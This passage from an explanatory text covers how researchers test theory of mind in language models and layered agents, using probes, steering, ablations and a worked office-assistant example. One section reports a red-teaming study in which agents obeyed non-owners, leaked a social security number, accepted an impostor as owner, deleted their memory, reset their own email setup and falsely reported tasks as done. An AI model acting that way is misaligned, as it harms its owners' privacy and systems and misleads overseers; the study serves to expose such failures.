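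A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Units called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations what a character in a story believes. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that information. To learn whether the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

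In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether beliefs could be read from the activations of Mistral-7B's attention heads. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement about the milk was true. Probes on most heads could not predict whether *Noor* would think it true, but on a few heads in the middle layers they were right over 80% of the time.

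Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations in various directions while the model answered questions with two options.

| Direction of the push | Correct when the belief is false | Correct when the belief is true | Both versions of a story correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Random | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Towards "the character thinks so" | 30% | 96% | 29% |
| Towards "the character thinks so, but it isn't so" | 66% | 85% | 58% |

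Pushing along the direction that tracked only the character's belief changed almost nothing, although the probe could decode that belief. Pushing along the direction that separated her belief from the facts doubled accuracy on false beliefs. In another model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true ones, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The push mainly made the model more likely to call people mistaken. A change in the answers therefore shows that a direction influences them, but not that it carries a correct belief.

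Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found a clearer case of unused information. People share something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and want either recognition or criticism. The final message is identical, and only an earlier sentence shows which they want. A probe on a small Qwen model identified the wish every time, even in phrasings the probe hadn't been trained on. Yet when people wanted recognition, only 65% of the model's replies avoided unrequested feedback. Pushing the activations at a later layer raised this to 98%, though a push that strong could also override an explicit request for criticism. Three of the six small models had this gap between the information a probe could find and the replies. It resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, except that the model hadn't been asked to state what the person wanted.

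Van Duijn and colleagues report that models represent the facts of a story quite steadily, but their representations of other people's beliefs shift with changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter. They also found that these representations improve with model size and with training to follow instructions.

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions from activations that the evidence doesn't support. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered Gemma-3-4B towards better answers about beliefs and saw activity linked to emotion rise and activity linked to analysis fall. They conclude that emotional understanding produces the improvement. But activity that changes along with the answers need not cause them, and accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 46.7%. If the questions had two options, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' study, random guessing would average 50%, slightly better than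 the steered model.

### Following a belief through the model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps by which Llama-3-70B answers a simple question. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains? According to Prakash and colleagues, the model does roughly this:

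1. It gives each person, container and drink a marker for the order in which it appeared.
2. It stores the markers for Carla and the cup alongside the word "coffee".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their markers to find out *which* drink is meant (the second one).
4. It looks back to the second drink and fetches the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". The best evidence for them comes from an experiment with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The answer there is "tea", the *first* drink. The researchers copied the activations at the end of this question into the same position in the original run. Doing this in a late layer changed the original answer from "coffee" to "tea". Doing it in a middle layer changed the answer to "beer", which is the right answer to neither question. The middle layers must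 have been carrying something like "the first drink", which in the original story is beer.

A third lookback deals with what people can see. If the text says that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses that sentence to add what Carla did to Bob's beliefs. Swapping the relevant activations changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of Carla's drink.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it predicts a surprising wrong answer. It is limited, though, to two-character stories that state outright who can see whom. Prakash and colleagues found similar steps in two other models, but they analysed only questions that the models had answered correctly, so the results don't show what happens when a model fails.

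Sahin and colleagues, discussed earlier, identify a likely controller for the last step. In the Qwen model they studied, one group of attention heads signals whether a belief still matches the world, and a later group retrieves either the old or the current location. The same signal appears in Python code, where a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, much as Sally keeps her old belief, while a second name for the same list follows the change. Sahin and colleagues also measured how far pushing the first group of heads shifted answers about beliefs. A push estimated from photographs worked slightly better than one estimated from beliefs, and one estimated from code worked three-quarters as well.

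An agent that tracks beliefs with general machinery isn't necessarily worse at it, but may lack something that people require. All the stories offered two locations, so a signal meaning "use the old one" was enough. In an office, Ruth and a colleague may each have a different outdated time in mind. Sahin and colleagues leave open how a model would keep the two apart. *Mechanist* (2026) reports separate heads for a model's own beliefs and for those it attributes to others, which may cause errors. When the two weren't coordinated, the model's knowledge could override the other person's belief, or the reverse.

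You et al. have begun to apply such methods to newer models (Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B) and to beliefs about beliefs. They hide one paragraph of a story from the part of the model that answers and measure how far the probability of its answer drops. They also separate out questions that have the same answer as a simpler question, such as where the object really is. A model could get these right by answering the simpler question, and a researcher tracing that shortcut might mistake it for reasoning about beliefs.

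### No switch for theory of mind

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed a model's parameters instead of its activations. They listed the parameters that mattered most for false-belief stories, removed those that mattered most for language in general, and overwrote the rest. Changing at most three parameters in 100,000 lowered Llama-3-8B's average score on eight kinds of story from 62% to 49%, and changing at most four in 100,000 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 67% to 43%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters had no such effect.

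The altered models also got worse at repeating a text and at a broad test of knowledge and understanding. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to how the models keep track of word positions. In Jamba, which handles positions differently, they found no set of parameters with this effect. The alterations evidently disturbed something that many tasks need, so they do not show that these parameters contain the model's theory of mind.

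The detailed scores don't look like a loss of theory of mind either. One version of Llama improved from 87.5% to 96% on stories about mislabelled containers, but fell from 41% to 17% when the container was open. It could still attribute false beliefs, but now did so even more often to people who could see the truth. Wu and colleagues also tried about 25 settings for each model and reported the most damaging one, which exaggerates the typical effect.

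### What Tom can use

Tom's assistant probably runs on a closed model, so he can't probe it or alter its activations. Its developer can, and the result would help the developer choose a repair. If the activations represent Ruth's mistaken belief but the assistant doesn't write to her, the developer should work on how the assistant acts on what it infers. If they don't represent it, a separate belief tracker may help more. Tom couldn't learn from either finding how often Ruth gets the message, and a model can give many bad replies even when the probe result is perfect, as happened with the birdhouse.

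He can run consistency tests because they need only questions and answers. They help most when he wants to give the assistant a new kind of work but has few test cases for it. If matched cases agree, it is more reasonable to extend trust from one to the other, but if they disagree, he should test the new work separately.

Fitting strategies to an agent's behavior requires hundreds of its choices and a plausible list of candidate strategies. That is too much effort for an assistant that sends meeting reminders, but it makes sense for one that will negotiate with suppliers who adapt to it. An assistant that only repeats what has worked before may do well for months against a passive supplier, then lose steadily to one who has noticed the pattern.

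## Testing the parts of a layered agent and describing them accurately

A tester who can't see inside a closed language model may still be able to see what passes between it and the rest of the agent. A belief tracker, for example, keeps its record as ordinary text or data, which the tester can read, correct, falsify or delete. Such tests help show which part of the agent contributed to a good decision.

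### How developers add social reasoning

The easiest method is to change the prompt. SimToM, a perspective-taking method, first removes the events a character missed, and the language model then answers from what is left. In Ruth's case, the new meeting time would disappear from the text. *PICTURE* (2026) describes a method that keeps the whole story and has the model write out what the character doesn't know, such as "Ruth doesn't know that the meeting is now at ten". This method did better than SimToM, but it also asks for step-by-step reasoning, which might have explained the difference. Its developers therefore added step-by-step reasoning to SimToM. SimToM didn't consistently improve, and PICTURE still did significantly better.

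A belief tracker can be a separate program, like the one that searches HOPTRACE's records, or a set of instructions. In *UserHarness* (2026), the language model does the tracking itself, following a prompt to keep a ledger of observations, beliefs and goals and update it by fixed rules. One rule is that people who see something happen believe the result. MindDial, a system that Chung and colleagues summarise, tracks a speaker's beliefs, the listener's predicted beliefs and the differences between them. In Tom's office, a difference between ten o'clock and three o'clock would mean that somebody should write to Ruth.

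Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, developed a method called Thought Tracing, which keeps several possible beliefs in play:

1. A language model goes through the text and notes what the person does and what the person can perceive.
2. It writes four hypotheses about what the person thinks and gives them equal weight.
3. When the person acts, it rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The ratings become the new weights.
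4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set that favours them.
5. The model summarises the weighted hypotheses and inserts the summary into the text before anyone asks a question.

This resembles the earlier calculation about Ruth's lunch message, except that the language model estimates the probabilities.

*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds a check based on dynamic epistemic logic, which represents a belief by the situations that a person considers possible. If Ruth believes that the contract is in the drawer, it is in the drawer in every situation she considers possible. Those situations change when she witnesses an event, but not when she misses one.

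Wu and colleagues used a program with these rules to work out the correct beliefs after every event in 20,000 generated stories. They then trained a checker, built on Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise wrong steps in written reasoning. For a new story, a smaller language model writes up to 1,024 chains of reasoning, the checker scores every step, and the system picks the answer with the highest total score. The logic program only supplies the training labels, so the checker's scores on a new story are learned estimates and don't prove that the reasoning is correct.

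*MetaMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of replying to a user into three stages. A "Theory-of-Mind Agent" proposes explanations of what the user thinks or feels, and a "Moral Agent" revises them to fit cultural, ethical and professional norms. A "Response Agent" then writes a reply, scores it for empathy and coherence, and tries again if the score is too low. The system draws on a "social memory" of the user's preferences and past emotions.

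### What the published ablations found

An ablation removes or replaces one component to see how it affects the system's performance. The table shows how three models did on ParaphrasedToMi, the reworded Sally-Anne-like stories, with and without parts of Thought Tracing.

| Model | No Thought Tracing | Full method | Without noting what the person perceives | With equal weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
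| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 76.0% | 59.8% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 71.3% | 58.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8% | 74.3% | 54.8% | 70.0% |

Nearly the whole gain disappears without the perception step. The weighting, the more sophisticated part of the method, adds only two to four points. This fits Pi and colleagues' results on transparent containers.

The weighting matters more on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about someone searching a house. Gemini lost nine points there without the weights but only two without the perception step, perhaps because the person's actions are the main clue. How much a component contributes therefore depends partly on the test.

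DEL-ToM used a checker model to raise Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on stories about nested beliefs from 47% to 81%. Choosing the most common of many answers didn't raise accuracy, so the gain came from the checker rather than the extra attempts. But the checker is larger than the model it helps, and it was trained on stories from the same generator as the test. On Kosinski's hand-written tasks, the gains were mostly smaller, and the smallest model got slightly worse at false beliefs. When the checker guided Qwen3-8B step by step, overall accuracy rose from 60% to 87%, but accuracy on plain facts fell from 96.5% to 80%.

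Zhang and colleagues removed MetaMind's components one at a time, with these results:

| Version | Eight kinds of social story | Simulated social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 73.8% | 39.4% |
| Full MetaMind | 80.5% | 73.9% |
| Without the Theory-of-Mind Agent's reasoning | 77.9% | 68.3% |
| Without the Moral Agent | 76.7% | 70.5% |
| Without the check on the reply | 79.1% | 57.8% |
| Without social memory | 75.4% | 63.9% |

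(The paper gives GPT-4's average on the stories as 71.5%, but its eight scores average 73.8%, so the gain is about seven points instead of nine.)

On the simulated tasks, removing the check on the reply lowered performance by 16 points, while removing the Theory-of-Mind Agent's reasoning lowered it by fewer than six. An ablation measures what a component adds to the remaining ones, so it understates the importance of work that they can take over. The other stages here also run on a language model, which may infer the user's thoughts without being told to, so the smaller drop doesn't show that working out what people think is unimportant.

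The benefit also shrinks as the language model improves. On ToMBench, MetaMind raised GPT-4's score from 74.8% to 81.0%, but raised OpenAI's o3 only from 90.3% to 92.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence "requires layered cognitive architectures", but their ablation shows only that one such design works worse with parts removed, and o3 without any of the layers scored higher than GPT-4 with all of them.

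### Removing a part and replacing its output

A component can influence an agent's choices without improving them. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian is walking to. One component estimates which places the pedestrian believes are closed. When the researchers trained a version without this component, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, which might suggest that the original predictor had not been using those estimates.

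But when they edited the component's output to mark the pedestrian's actual destination as closed, the predicted probability of that destination reliably fell. So the predictor was using the estimates, although they weren't good enough to help much. They were right for 76% of the places, which is worse than calling every place open. That would be right at least 79% of the time, because the pedestrian never believes that more than five of the 24 places are closed. On the places believed closed, the component's F1 score, which penalises both missed closures and false alarms, was only 33%.

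Replacing beliefs with correct ones is just as informative. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with several recent models in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, using a scheduling task similar to Tom's problem. Five people have to fit five meetings into their calendars, and some of them haven't heard about a change. The model reads everything and must produce the best plan from each person's point of view.

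Claude Opus 5.5 got every belief right in all 455 cases of one comparison, but produced the best plan in only 68% of them. In a related comparison, giving it the correct beliefs raised its share of best plans from 69% to 77% when the beliefs were written in prose, and to 84% when they were written in symbols. Better belief tracking couldn't fix the remaining failures, because the model already had the correct beliefs.

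### Five tests for the office assistant

Suppose Tom's assistant has a reader that extracts facts from messages, a belief tracker and a planner. A tester could run the following steps on a few hundred invented cases.

1. **Score the tracker alone.** The tester compares its record with the right answers, and scores outdated beliefs separately. In Yin and colleagues' cases with private updates, copying the true calendars into everyone's mind would get 98.5% of the entries right but none of the outdated ones.
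2. **Give the planner perfect beliefs.** Any failures that remain come from the planner or from carrying out the plan. This is narrower than EnactToM's control, which gave every agent all the private facts.
3. **Give the planner wrong beliefs.** The tester changes the record from "Ruth thinks the meeting is at three" to "Ruth thinks it is at ten" and leaves everything else alone. A planner that relies on the record will now stay silent. A false entry about someone who isn't invited should change nothing.
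4. **Remove the tracker.** The planner now has to work from the messages themselves. The tester compares the score with that of the complete assistant on the same cases.
5. **Alter the inputs to the whole assistant.** The tester rewords Ruth's message, adds irrelevant mail, and deletes the remark about lunch. Without that remark, the assistant should be less sure that she expects to present at three.

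Removing an input can reveal that the agent never used it. When Yan and colleagues gave two small image-processing models a blank image instead of the picture of the scene, the models' behaviour hardly changed. Someone who saw only the normal runs might have assumed that the models were responding to the picture.

The results have to be read together:

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The tracker is poor, but the planner does well with perfect beliefs | A better tracker should help |
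| The tracker is accurate, but the planner does badly even with perfect beliefs | The planner needs the work |
| Both do well alone, but the assistant does badly | Information gets lost between them or arrives too late |
| Wrong beliefs don't change the action | The planner ignores the record, follows a blanket rule, or relies on the original messages |
| Wrong beliefs change the action, but removing the tracker doesn't lower the score | The planner uses the record, but can do as well without it, or the record is too poor to help |
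| Everything works until the inputs change | The assistant depends on familiar wording or an irrelevant cue |

An assistant can pass tests of single decisions and still fail to finish a job. In Yin and colleagues' household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B, when given correct beliefs, made the right choice in 216 of 218 single decisions but completed only one of 40 whole tasks. In 35 of the 40, it never assigned anyone anything to do.

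### From the parts to the whole

Suppose the reader succeeds in 97% of cases, the tracker in 95% when it gets the right facts, and the planner in 80% when it gets the right beliefs. If all three must succeed and their errors are independent, the assistant succeeds in

0.97 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.737

or about 74% of cases. Most of the loss comes from the planner. A perfect tracker would raise the total only to 78%, while a planner that was right 90% of the time would raise it to 83%.

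Real errors are often correlated, because the same cases are hard for every part. A sarcastic message in a long thread can cause errors in the reader, the tracker and the planner, especially if one language model does all three jobs. If every part has to succeed, the agent's overall success rate is between 72% and 80%, whatever the correlation. It is 80% if the smaller parts fail only in cases where the planner also fails, and 72% if no two parts ever fail in the same case, because the failures then add up to 28%.

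If the assistant's measured success rate falls below this range, at 60% for instance, the parts work worse together than they did in separate tests, perhaps because the tracker's record confuses the planner. If the rate is above it, at 87%, some right actions must follow from mistakes. For example, the tracker might record that Ruth expects the meeting at two instead of three. The record is wrong, but the assistant still sends her the new time.

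An agent can often make the right choice without correctly modeling people's beliefs. GPT-6.1 Sol made 183 correct choices in Yin and colleagues' household decisions, but in 70 of those cases its separate account of people's beliefs contained at least one error. Some of those errors were about objects that didn't matter to the choice. In the scheduling task, a planner could ignore everyone's beliefs, use the best plan for the true calendars, and still be right in 466 of 485 cases. Only the other 19 tested whether a model took the person's point of view. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 19 right, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got ten each.

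Errors can also spread over time. Shen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction*, warn that one faulty step can pass from agent to agent and derail the whole job. If the tracker wrongly records on Monday that Ruth has read the contract, every decision about the contract that week may rest on that mistake. A 95% success rate per entry could then mean a few ruined weeks instead of a small error every day. The tester should therefore also run long cases in which the assistant relies on its earlier records.

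### Common ways to claim too much

People often credit the language model with work that the prompt or another component did. Saxena and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting behaviour in SimpleToM stories from 29% to 70% by reminding it of the characters' mental states and adapting it to the task. The higher score measures the model with this help. UserHarness's prompt includes the principle that people act on their beliefs and not on hidden facts, so a good score doesn't show that the model would have applied it unprompted.

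A component's name isn't evidence of its function. MetaMind's Theory-of-Mind Agent is named for what its prompt asks it to do. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a similar problem inside language models. The researchers identified "theory of mind" networks in 20 models and switched them off. For networks found by some of the methods, this harmed object tracking about as much as social reasoning, so "object-tracking network" might have been an equally good name.

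Another mistake is to generalise from one test. Zhang and colleagues say that MetaMind brings language models to human level on key theory-of-mind tasks. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and people still scored slightly higher in the categories the paper highlights (89.3% against 88.6% on beliefs, for instance). Even a perfect score on one test may not carry over to another. In one of Yin and colleagues' scheduling comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the best plan in all 335 cases, but it failed three of 40 household tasks.

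Some people take a system's talk about its own mind as evidence that it is good at social reasoning. An assistant that writes "I understand how Ruth must feel" may seem better at it than one that says it is only a program. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, March 2026) tested this connection by comparing three small models with altered copies that lacked the effects of safety training, which discourages chatbots from claiming to be conscious. The altered copies attributed much more consciousness, sentience and agency to themselves, but their scores on three theory-of-mind tests didn't change significantly.

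The largest change was a drop of about four points on Hi-ToM, which narrowly missed statistical significance, so a small effect is still possible. All three models are also far weaker than current ones. But the result shows that a model's claims to have a mind can change a lot without a similar change in how well it reasons about other minds. So Tom shouldn't trust his assistant more because it says it understands Ruth, or less because it denies having feelings.

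### What may be said about the whole

A defender of layered agents could rightly reply that examining the parts separately can miss an ability that only the whole system has. A program that searches records can't read Ruth's message, and a language model that reads it may lose track of who knows what, but together they may work out what she believes. It would be odd to say the assistant lacks this ability just because no single part has it, whether or not it genuinely understands her.

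The ability then belongs to the combination. The language model might not have it in another product, and the assistant might lose it with a different tracker. Component tests are still useful because they indicate which changes could destroy the ability. The table gives the strongest statement that each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | Strongest statement |
|---|---|
| High scores on new stories, including some with well-informed characters | "Answers first-order belief questions in short stories" |
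| The tracker's record is right for everyone in a thread, including people with outdated beliefs | "Keeps track of who believes what in threads like these" |
| Changing a recorded belief changes the action appropriately | "Uses its record of people's beliefs when it chooses what to do" |
| The score falls when the tester removes the tracker, but not when the tester removes an unrelated part | "The tracker improves this agent's performance on this task" |
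| The whole agent acts correctly in new and altered cases, including some where it should stay silent | "This agent acts well on what colleagues know about meetings, in cases like those tested" |
| The same agent also succeeds with contracts, travel and other work that its developers didn't tune it for | "This agent acts well on what colleagues know across these kinds of office work" |

Each statement about the agent should name its language model, reasoning setting, prompt and other components. If the supplier replaces the model, earlier statements describe an agent that Tom no longer has.

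## What observation of agents in use adds

Testers can only write cases for problems they have thought of. Agents in use also meet odd requests, half-finished tools and conversations that move between channels. Observers have found failures in use that a question test would probably have missed, but the causes of those failures are much harder to identify.

### Two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran for two weeks in a laboratory. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Each had an owner, but other people could also write to it. The team encouraged the twenty AI researchers who took part to try to break the agents.

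The paper reports eleven cases of failure. Among other things, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away private information, damaged their owners' systems and reported jobs as done when they weren't. In several cases, an agent misjudged what someone could see or was entitled to, or even who was speaking:

- **A secret in a public channel.** An agent called Ash agreed to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. It said it would reply only by email, but it also mentioned the secret in a public Discord channel. The person then asked it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for this, so with the person's approval it reset its own email setup. Its owner had to reinstall the setup, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.
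- **A number inside an email.** Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give an outsider a social security number from its owner's email. When asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number and bank details.
- **A false owner.** Ash recognised an impostor in a channel where it could compare accounts. In a new private conversation, it accepted the impostor as its owner and deleted the files that held its memory.

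Another incident resembles a false-belief story. An agent called Flux mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so the two could compare. Ash correctly explained that Flux was reading its own messages as someone else's, but didn't step in. Flux realized its mistake after about six minutes. Ash had shown literal theory of mind but not the functional kind, although nobody had asked it to help.

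Successes can be misleading too. Two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They rightly rejected the claim, but they had checked it by messaging the owner's Discord account. If the email had been true, the impostor would have controlled that account too, and the check would have failed.

### What a case report can show

One clear case proves that a failure can happen in a given system. Jarvis's owner doesn't need to know how often Jarvis would send out a social security number before restricting who can read the mail. Case reports also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, such as Flux's imaginary twin.

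They don't reveal how often a failure happens, and Shapira and colleagues say that they weren't trying to estimate this. They didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers failed to pass as an agent's owner before one succeeded. Suppose that a trick works 1% of the time and that twenty researchers each try it ten times. The chance that it works at least once is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

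If the trick works 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success over many attempts is nearly 100%. One success is therefore weak evidence of how often the trick works. People found these failures by looking for them, as with ExploreToM's stories.

The cause is also uncertain. Shapira and colleagues say that some of the failures could be interpreted as theory-of-mind deficits, but leave the question open. Jarvis may have recognised a direct request for a social security number as something to refuse, then overlooked the number in a longer text, without considering whether the outsider was entitled to the email. Or its training to be helpful may have outweighed a correct judgement about the outsider. When Ash accepted the impostor as its owner, the evidence against the impostor was in a different conversation, which Ash couldn't see. A person with no memory of that conversation might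 have been fooled too.

### Missing information or a wrong inference

To separate these causes, a researcher needs to know what the agent could have worked out from the information it had. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tried to establish this for language models. They used recorded conversations between people, so their results don't come from a deployed agent. In the recordings, a searcher walks through rooms looking for boxes while a director with an incomplete map gives instructions over an audio link.

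Kowalyshyn and Scheutz gave three models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and a small Gemma model) the transcripts of six conversations, which contained 1,142 utterances. After each utterance, the models recorded what the searcher and the director believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Two people did the same from the transcripts alone. The researchers compared all these notes with a set made by people who had also watched video from a camera on the searcher's head.

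They conclude that the models can keep their beliefs about the two partners consistent from turn to turn, but often fail to ground them in the situation. Errors clustered where speakers referred to locations or stumbled over their words. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote down 1,510 beliefs, goals and commitments that the video-based notes neither confirmed nor contradicted, compared with 645 for o3-mini, 446 for Gemma and 233 for the people.

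The comparison with people is shaky, though. With all kinds of error combined, the people made more than o3-mini or Gemma. Also, each model judged its own notes, and Claude judged the people's. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked one conversation by hand, only 52% of the errors Claude had found in the people's notes were real.

The distinction between two sources of error is more useful than the totals. Some errors involved facts that were visible on the video but never mentioned, so nobody could have learned them from the transcript. Others involved facts that the reader could have worked out from the transcript but got wrong. An office assistant that can't hear phone calls will make errors of the first kind however well it reasons.

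### Feeling understood

Tom might simply ask his colleagues whether the assistant understands them. The available studies suggest that their answers would be a poor measure.

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had 68 people make burgers in a computer game with a partner run by GPT-4o mini. Everyone played three rounds with a module that inferred the player's intentions and three without it. The researchers randomly assigned players to one of four rules about who could send messages. Players felt that the version with the module understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the teams' best scores didn't differ significantly between versions. They averaged 181 with the module and 177 without it when nobody could send messages, and 169 and 176 when only the human could.

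In earlier trials, where a simple program played in the human's place, the module raised the average score from 115.5 to 136. Each version played only ten games, so the gain may have been partly luck, but it is still a reason not to rely on simulated partners.

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, came closer to comparing how well users felt understood with how well the agent understood them. Over 14 days, 19 people had 1,093 sessions with an emotional-support agent. They rated their own feelings on nine-point scales before and after each conversation, and the agent made its own estimates, which they never saw. Its initial estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant they felt were off by 1.2 points on average, and its estimates of how calm or agitated they felt were only weakly related to their ratings. Users scored its understanding 5.45 out of 7 on average, and these scores had little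 to do with the size of its errors. Most of the scores were probably close together, which makes a relationship harder to detect. The study measured feelings, and an agent might do better or worse with beliefs.

Neither study directly shows that users overestimate how well an agent understands them. To show this, researchers would have to ask users how often the agent is right about them and compare their answers with how often it is.

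People also keep many of their reactions to themselves. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to write private notes while they chatted with one of 20 models. The notes contained about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, but the messages revealed only 450. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer the notes from the conversations, and a language model scored how similar their guesses were to the notes on a five-point scale. The guesses averaged 2.9 for people's reasons for sending a message and 2.5 for their reactions to a reply. No people attempted the same task, so it isn't clear how much better anyone could do.

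Users may fail to notice a weak agent even when it costs them money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded goods on behalf of 69 employees for a week in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker agents didn't notice they were losing out. The difference in prices may not have come from theory of mind, but the users' failure to notice it shows that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an agent is doing well.

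### Does a better model of the user help?

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired a programming agent with a second agent that records the user's goals and preferences. With simulated users, the pair solved 59.7% of tasks, compared with 18.1% for the programming agent alone. The tasks favoured the pair because the instructions were deliberately vague and the users' preferences were in records of past sessions.

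Zhou and colleagues then gave the system to 17 professional developers for three weeks of their normal work. Over 209 sessions, it made 174 suggestions about what the developer wanted. The developers accepted 74% of them unchanged and another 12% after changes. There was no comparison group, so the trial doesn't show that the developers worked better or faster. Acceptance doesn't prove that the system understood the developer, either. One suggestion that the paper presents as useful was to add tests for a new function, which many developers would accept from someone who knew nothing about them.

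Sometimes the user models the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Language models scored each person's prompts for signs that the person was considering what the AI knew. People with higher scores did better with the AI, but had no clear advantage alone. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the 95% interval for the extra benefit (0.02 to 1.26) barely excludes zero. Riedl and Weidmann also acknowledge that a clear prompt can get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew.

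Users adapt in other ways too. Nine of the 19 people in the emotional-support study said they had changed how they wrote or talked to the agent, and one had learned to state emotions outright. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a small usability study, found that some newcomers typed only the first step of a task, which the agents treated as the whole task. Others wrote very detailed instructions to keep the agent from going wrong. If Ruth learns to write "I haven't seen any changes to Thursday", the assistant will make fewer mistakes about her even though it hasn't improved. It may then fail with a new colleague who hasn't learned to write this way.

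### What to log in a trial

Tom can learn more from a trial in his own office if he records, for each case, what the assistant could have known, what it inferred, what it did, and what the other person believed. The table shows four versions of the case in which the client meeting moves from three o'clock to ten.

| The assistant could have known | It inferred | It did | Ruth believed | Likely explanation |
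|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth wrote that she would finish her slides over lunch | She knows it is at ten | Nothing | Three | Wrong inference |
| Nothing useful, because she mentioned lunch only on the phone | She knows it is at ten | Nothing | Three | Missing information, though it could have asked |
| Ruth wrote that she would finish her slides over lunch | She thinks it is at three | Nothing | Three | It didn't act on a correct inference |
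| Ruth wrote that she would finish her slides over lunch | She knows it is at ten | Sent her the new time, as it does for every change | Three | A blanket rule hid a wrong inference |

Ruth misses the meeting in all of the first three cases, so Tom cannot tell them apart without the log, and the fourth case looks to him like a success.

For the first column, the system should save the messages and calendar entries as they were when the assistant made its decision, since someone may edit the calendar later. It should also save who could read each channel, along with the model's name, prompt and settings.

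The assistant's inference about what Ruth believes is harder to record. If the assistant has a belief tracker, the log can include the tracker's entry for Ruth. Otherwise, a tester can ask a paused copy of the assistant what Ruth believes, so that the question doesn't remind the working assistant to consider her.

The record of what the assistant did should come from the mail server and the calendar. Ash's report that it had deleted the secret shows why the assistant's own account isn't enough.

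Only Ruth can say what she believed, so someone has to ask her, and the question mustn't give away the answer. "When is Thursday's client meeting?" is better than "Did you know that the meeting is now at ten?" Someone should ask before the assistant's message reaches her, since she may later misremember what she thought. But even a neutral question may prompt her to check the calendar, so Tom should have someone ask in only a small random sample of cases, analyse those separately, and make sure that Ruth learns the right time if her answer is wrong.

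The sample should come from all calendar changes, including those the assistant sent no message about. A log of sent messages would leave out every case in which it wrongly stayed silent, and Ruth can't complain about a missing message if she doesn't know she needed it. A random sample also gives Tom an estimate of how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, which *Agents of Chaos* couldn't provide.

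A log like this contains private information about what people know and think. To protect the developers' privacy, Zhou and colleagues collected neither their code nor their conversations, which limits how well anyone can tell why a suggestion failed. Tom should get his colleagues' consent, restrict who can read the log, and delete it after a fixed period. He should also let Ruth see and correct what the assistant has recorded about her, since her corrections would show him the assistant's mistakes.

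## How much evidence is enough to rely on an agent

Suppose tests and a trial show that Tom's assistant is right about what Ruth knows in 96% of cases. Whether he should let it act on those judgements depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the assistant could ask instead.

### No official pass mark

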